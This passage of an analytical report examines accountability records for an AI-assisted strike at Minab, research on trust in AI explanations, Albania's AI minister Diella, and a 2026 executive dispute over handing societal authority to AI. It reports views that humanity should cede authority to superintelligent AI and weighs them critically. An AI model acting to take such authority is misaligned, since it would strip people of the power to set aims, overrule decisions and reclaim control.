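| Review and vetting files | Who examined the site, and whether they opened a recent image |
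| Approvals for each missile | Who approved it, and what they knew after the first impact |

Investigators could also use these records to test the charge of overreliance, by comparing how often staff opened a recent satellite image for sites that Maven recommended and for sites that analysts proposed. If staff checked 80% of the analysts' sites but only 30% of Maven's, that would be good evidence that they were relying on the recommendation instead of checking, though not conclusive, because Maven might have recommended sites that looked easier.

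None of this requires an explanation of how Claude or any other model works inside. Suppose a network ranked the school highly because the school was labeled "naval facility" and stood beside a naval base. A perfect explanation of the network's weights would show that the ranking was reasonable given the input. The error would be in the label, and investigators would need to know where it came from, who could have corrected it and who acted on it.

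The model's inner workings would matter if, for example, image-recognition software had examined a recent picture of the school and still classified it as military. Investigators would then want to know what in the picture led to that classification, but they would first need the logs to find out whether this had happened.

Legal responsibility depends on the records too. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Just Security, writing when less was known, thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely, because prosecutors would have to prove intent and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because that requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed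 to perform it. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", whether or not anyone meant to hit a school, because the military had to take all feasible precautions. A record showing that someone in the chain had read the 2019 note would change the case considerably.

### The moral crumple zone

Blaming Claude too early would be an error much like blaming England's "mutant algorithm". In a 2016 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse error, in which the nearest human is blamed for a failure in a system they barely controlled. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the human absorbs the blame and protects the system and its designers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

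One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but that meant only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

At Minab, the nearest human might be the officer who entered the coordinates or the commander who approved them. Petraeus may well be right that a person made the final decision, but we can't tell from that how much control the person had. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Central Command had many officers and had compiled much of its list in advance, so the actual time per target could be far longer. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have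 very little time to review such targets. If the officer saw only a label that looked current and had no way to find the 2019 note, blaming that officer alone would be a clear example of what Elish describes.

Elish's argument would not apply if the commander had time for vetting and chose to skip it, because the commander would have had a real chance to prevent the strike. Her argument is a reason to find out how much control people had, but it doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. Just Security argues that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval, which is reasonable only if the military gives that person the time and information to refuse.

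In an earlier disaster in 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. The recordings established that the crew, not the radar, had made the mistake, but they could not establish why. Some critics pointed to the ship's displays, which gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling.

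Some of the people with the most control over what happened at Minab may not have been directly involved in the strike. Officials had known since at least 2020 that the target database was in poor condition, and others decided how many civilian-harm specialists to keep. Neither group appears in Maven's logs or signed the approval, so an inquiry would also need to examine the budgets, staffing decisions and warnings from the years before the war.

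## Public trust, Albania's AI minister and the dispute over handing decisions to AI

Most people will never see a targeting system's logs or read a screening trial, but they pay for public AI systems and are affected by their decisions. In surveys, many people are wary of AI in general but accept it for particular public tasks. They also want explanations, but experiments show that an explanation can make people trust bad advice. That is a problem for proposals to let AI govern, because advice on governing is especially hard to test.

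### What people ask for

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read descriptions of 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was that people could understand how the system reached its decisions, even if the system was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly according to whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of about 3.7.

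The researchers then had participants move a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy in both the first version (112 people) and the second (1,344 people). They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, as when an AI allocates vaccines during a shortage. In an earlier study, people had cared most about explanations under these same conditions.

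The preference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many answers probably favored the opposite. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The slider also offered an unrealistic choice, since nobody would want a completely inaccurate system to allocate vaccines. Rudin's examples suggest that the real choice is often between models that differ in accuracy by about a percentage point. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it sound more important.

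A British survey with different wording gave a very different result. In late 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 4,000 people which of several statements came closest to their view. Only 10% chose the statement that accuracy matters more than an explanation. People could also choose the statement that humans should always make the decisions and explain them, a view they could not express on the slider.

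Some people who ask for an explanation may mainly want a person to be responsible. Ploug (2021) asked Danes to choose between hospital AI systems that differed in several ways at once. Whether a doctor kept final responsibility accounted for nearly half the weight in their choices, and whether the system was explainable accounted for just over a quarter.

What the AI is used for also matters. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that jurors in two citizens' juries cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other areas when providing them reduced accuracy. Jurors who wanted explanations said these would help people improve their prospects and help staff find biases. A rejected job applicant can use such information more easily than a patient with a suspected stroke. None of these studies repeats the slider experiment, so they can't directly confirm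 its result.

### Recent surveys

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in various tasks. About 74% thought it should have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for fraud in benefits claims, 66% in developing medicines and 61% in identifying criminal suspects. But 60% thought it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

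These answers reflect the purpose of a task more than AI's record at it. Support for using AI to find benefits fraud was nearly as high as for using it to forecast the weather, although AI forecasts have a far better record than the Dutch fraud models. "At least a small role" could mean anything from sorting paperwork to choosing whose home to search, so the 70% is weak evidence that Americans would accept a system like Smart Check.

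Trust in AI differs widely between countries. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but the share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Online panels in poorer countries may include too many educated city dwellers, which could account for part of that gap.

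Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries asked instead whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. A person can be concerned about AI and still rely on it, so the two surveys' figures are not comparable.

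All of these answers came before the mathematical breakthroughs and the Minab strike of 2026. In November 2026, Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that recent polls had found broad support for more oversight of AI.

### What explanations do to trust

An explanation can persuade people without telling them anything. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. Adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" raised this to 93%, about the same as giving a real reason. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none, so people seem to have paid more attention when the favour was bigger.

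In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with a program that recommends meals. People who got empty explanations reported about as much trust in the program as people who got real ones. The study had only 30 participants, and choosing a meal, like copying five pages, matters less than choosing a medical treatment.

Real explanations can also mislead. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had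 too much information to take in. This casts doubt on the hope that officials will catch a model's errors if they can see how it works.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people followed bad advice less often when the explanations made mistakes easy to spot. Anyone can see whether a highlighted route crosses a wall, but a doctor looking at a heat map of a lung has to guess what the network responded to.

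### Trust with and without good grounds

A rise in trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation has worked. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 85% and 60%, so the user also accepts more wrong answers.

| AI's accuracy | User's accuracy without explanations | User's accuracy with explanations |
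|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 76% |
| 50% | 65% | 62.5% |

With the better AI, the explanations help only because they persuade users to agree with it more often. A user who accepted every answer without reading the explanations would score 80%. With the worse AI, the same explanations do harm. Users need to know how often the AI is right, which they learn from tests.

Philosophers distinguish between feeling trust and having grounds for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs, a question that a survey can't answer.

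Inkeri Koskinen has argued that opaque AI undermines the grounds for trust in science, because scientists must be able to trust someone who takes responsibility for each step. Koskinen thinks somebody should be able to explain on request how a classification was made. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that scientists need to trust one another but thinks people can take responsibility for an opaque system, and points to similarities between the opacity of AI and of human minds. Peters seems right about well-tested systems. The researchers who ran the MASAI trial can take responsibility for what happened to the women in it, but not for an untested use of Transpara.

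### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government asked the public to trust an AI system before it had a record in the job. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, to oversee public procurement, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). Rama said that bribes and threats would not work on Diella and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Ministries were to hand the power to award contracts to the AI step by step, according to the news site Firstpost, but the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be.

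Corruption was a real problem, and Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, cites figures showing that 30 former high officials had been prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases.

Diella's known record was in helping citizens obtain documents, which is little evidence that it can compare bids for public contracts. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) describes how the National Agency for Information Society built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. It had worked since January 2025 as an assistant on the state's website for public services, and officials said it had helped issue about 36,600 documents, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*.

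Diella's appointment was symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, according to TechBriefly's *Albania appoints Diella AI minister for public procurement* (2025). Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democrats in parliament, called Diella's status unconstitutional and the idea "buffoonery", according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. The president's decree had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person was formally accountable for it.

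Even a system that nobody can bribe may award a corrupt contract. Suppose three firms secretly agree that one will bid €10 million for work worth €7 million and the others will bid more. An honest evaluator, human or machine, will pick the €10 million bid. An official can also write the requirements so that only one firm meets them. To prevent both, somebody has to monitor how ministries write tenders and how firms behave, as well as how bids are scored.

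The agency that built Diella is now under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the first anniversary of the appointment. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That claim goes further than an investigation can support, and the reported allegations concern the agency's conduct rather than any decision by Diella. Still, the people who set up and maintain a system can influence it even if it cannot be bribed.

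By late 2026 the government's plans were much more modest. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027. This suggests that Diella had not been awarding the country's contracts. In November Rama presented a new system in which a central body buys on behalf of ministries. AI will support every stage, but people will make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella's part in the launch was a video message, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and Rama announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella.

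Critics also worry that officials will blame AI for unpopular decisions. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes an observer's joke: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." Nussberger and colleagues describe officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" when a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An AI minister with a face and a name would be even easier to blame, and could not be made to resign in any meaningful way.

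### The November 2026 dispute

Diella had less power than its title implied. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about whether far more capable systems should ever hold such power. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, citing anonymous people familiar with internal discussions.

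Mills also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

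Rival executives had already opposed a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics, presumably the Riemann proof, by writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, as Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

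Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were efficient. Axios stood by its report. Amodei pointed to earlier statements in favour of democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address the remarks that prompted the dispute.

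Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation has some merit, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. But each executive has a commercial reason to present their own company as the responsible one, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

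Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject rule by AI. Amodei's defence depends on a distinction between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for those examples, but much of government consists of tasks. A system that awards a road contract, refuses a benefit or grades an exam both completes a task and exercises public power. Amodei's distinction therefore doesn't settle who should make such decisions, and Altman and Wang don't address that question in their quoted remarks.

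A more useful test might be whether people can still set the system's aims, overrule its decisions and take the job back. Under Utah's acne pilot, for example, the state must approve each increase in the AI's authority. A public body could formally keep all three powers but be unable to use them if none of its staff still knew how to do the work.

### Testing a cure and testing a society

People who favour handing some decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars crash less than human drivers, it is irrational or even unethical to keep driving. This argument works best where people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it soon afterwards.

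Meyer's *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why* summarises the essayist Mikael Huuhtanen's argument that much advice is harder to test than a cure. In his comparison, a dog may learn that going to the vet sometimes brings relief, but it will never understand microbiology. Advanced AI might leave people in the same position, with knowledge that works but that they cannot understand. They could accept an unexplained cure because their own bodies would test it, but they could not test unexplained advice on how to organise a society without living through the consequences.

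One patient's recovery doesn't show that a cure works, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Testing a cure requires a trial with many patients and a control group. Some effects also take decades to appear, and *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* points out that human bodies give no fast feedback on a treatment's long-term effects.

Governments can test policies too, by trying them on a small scale and reversing them if they fail. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor mothers whose children attended school and had health checks. Researchers randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to start later, and school enrolment rose more in the villages that started early. An AI system could have proposed the scheme without giving reasons, and the trial would have been just as informative.

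However, a small trial can miss effects that appear only when everyone takes part. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested help for young French jobseekers in 235 areas, varying the share who got it from area to area. Those who got help found jobs faster, but partly at the expense of others looking for the same jobs. An ordinary trial would have made the help look like a success. The researchers detected the problem because they had anticipated it, which is harder if nobody knows why a policy is supposed to work. Some policies, such as a new currency or a promise to defend an ally, can't be tried in just a few towns.

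People also have to agree on what counts as success. Nearly all patients and doctors want the patient to survive, but people disagree about whether a state should attach conditions to help for the poor, and a trial showing that conditional payments raise school enrolment can't settle that. Patients can also usually refuse to join a trial, while residents of a town that tries a new policing method cannot.

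Reversal is least certain for the policy the executives were arguing about. If a government let an AI system run its budget for ten years, officials might lose the skill to do it themselves, and firms and voters would have planned around the system's choices. If people also judged the system by statistics it produced, they might not notice that officials should take the job back.

An explanation is therefore more useful for social advice than for a drug, because it may give people something to check before they act. Suppose an AI recommends a new tax and predicts that few firms will move abroad. If it states its assumptions about how firms respond to taxes, economists can compare them with what happened after earlier tax changes. They should make that comparison even if the explanation sounds convincing, since people in the experiments often accepted explanations of wrong answers.
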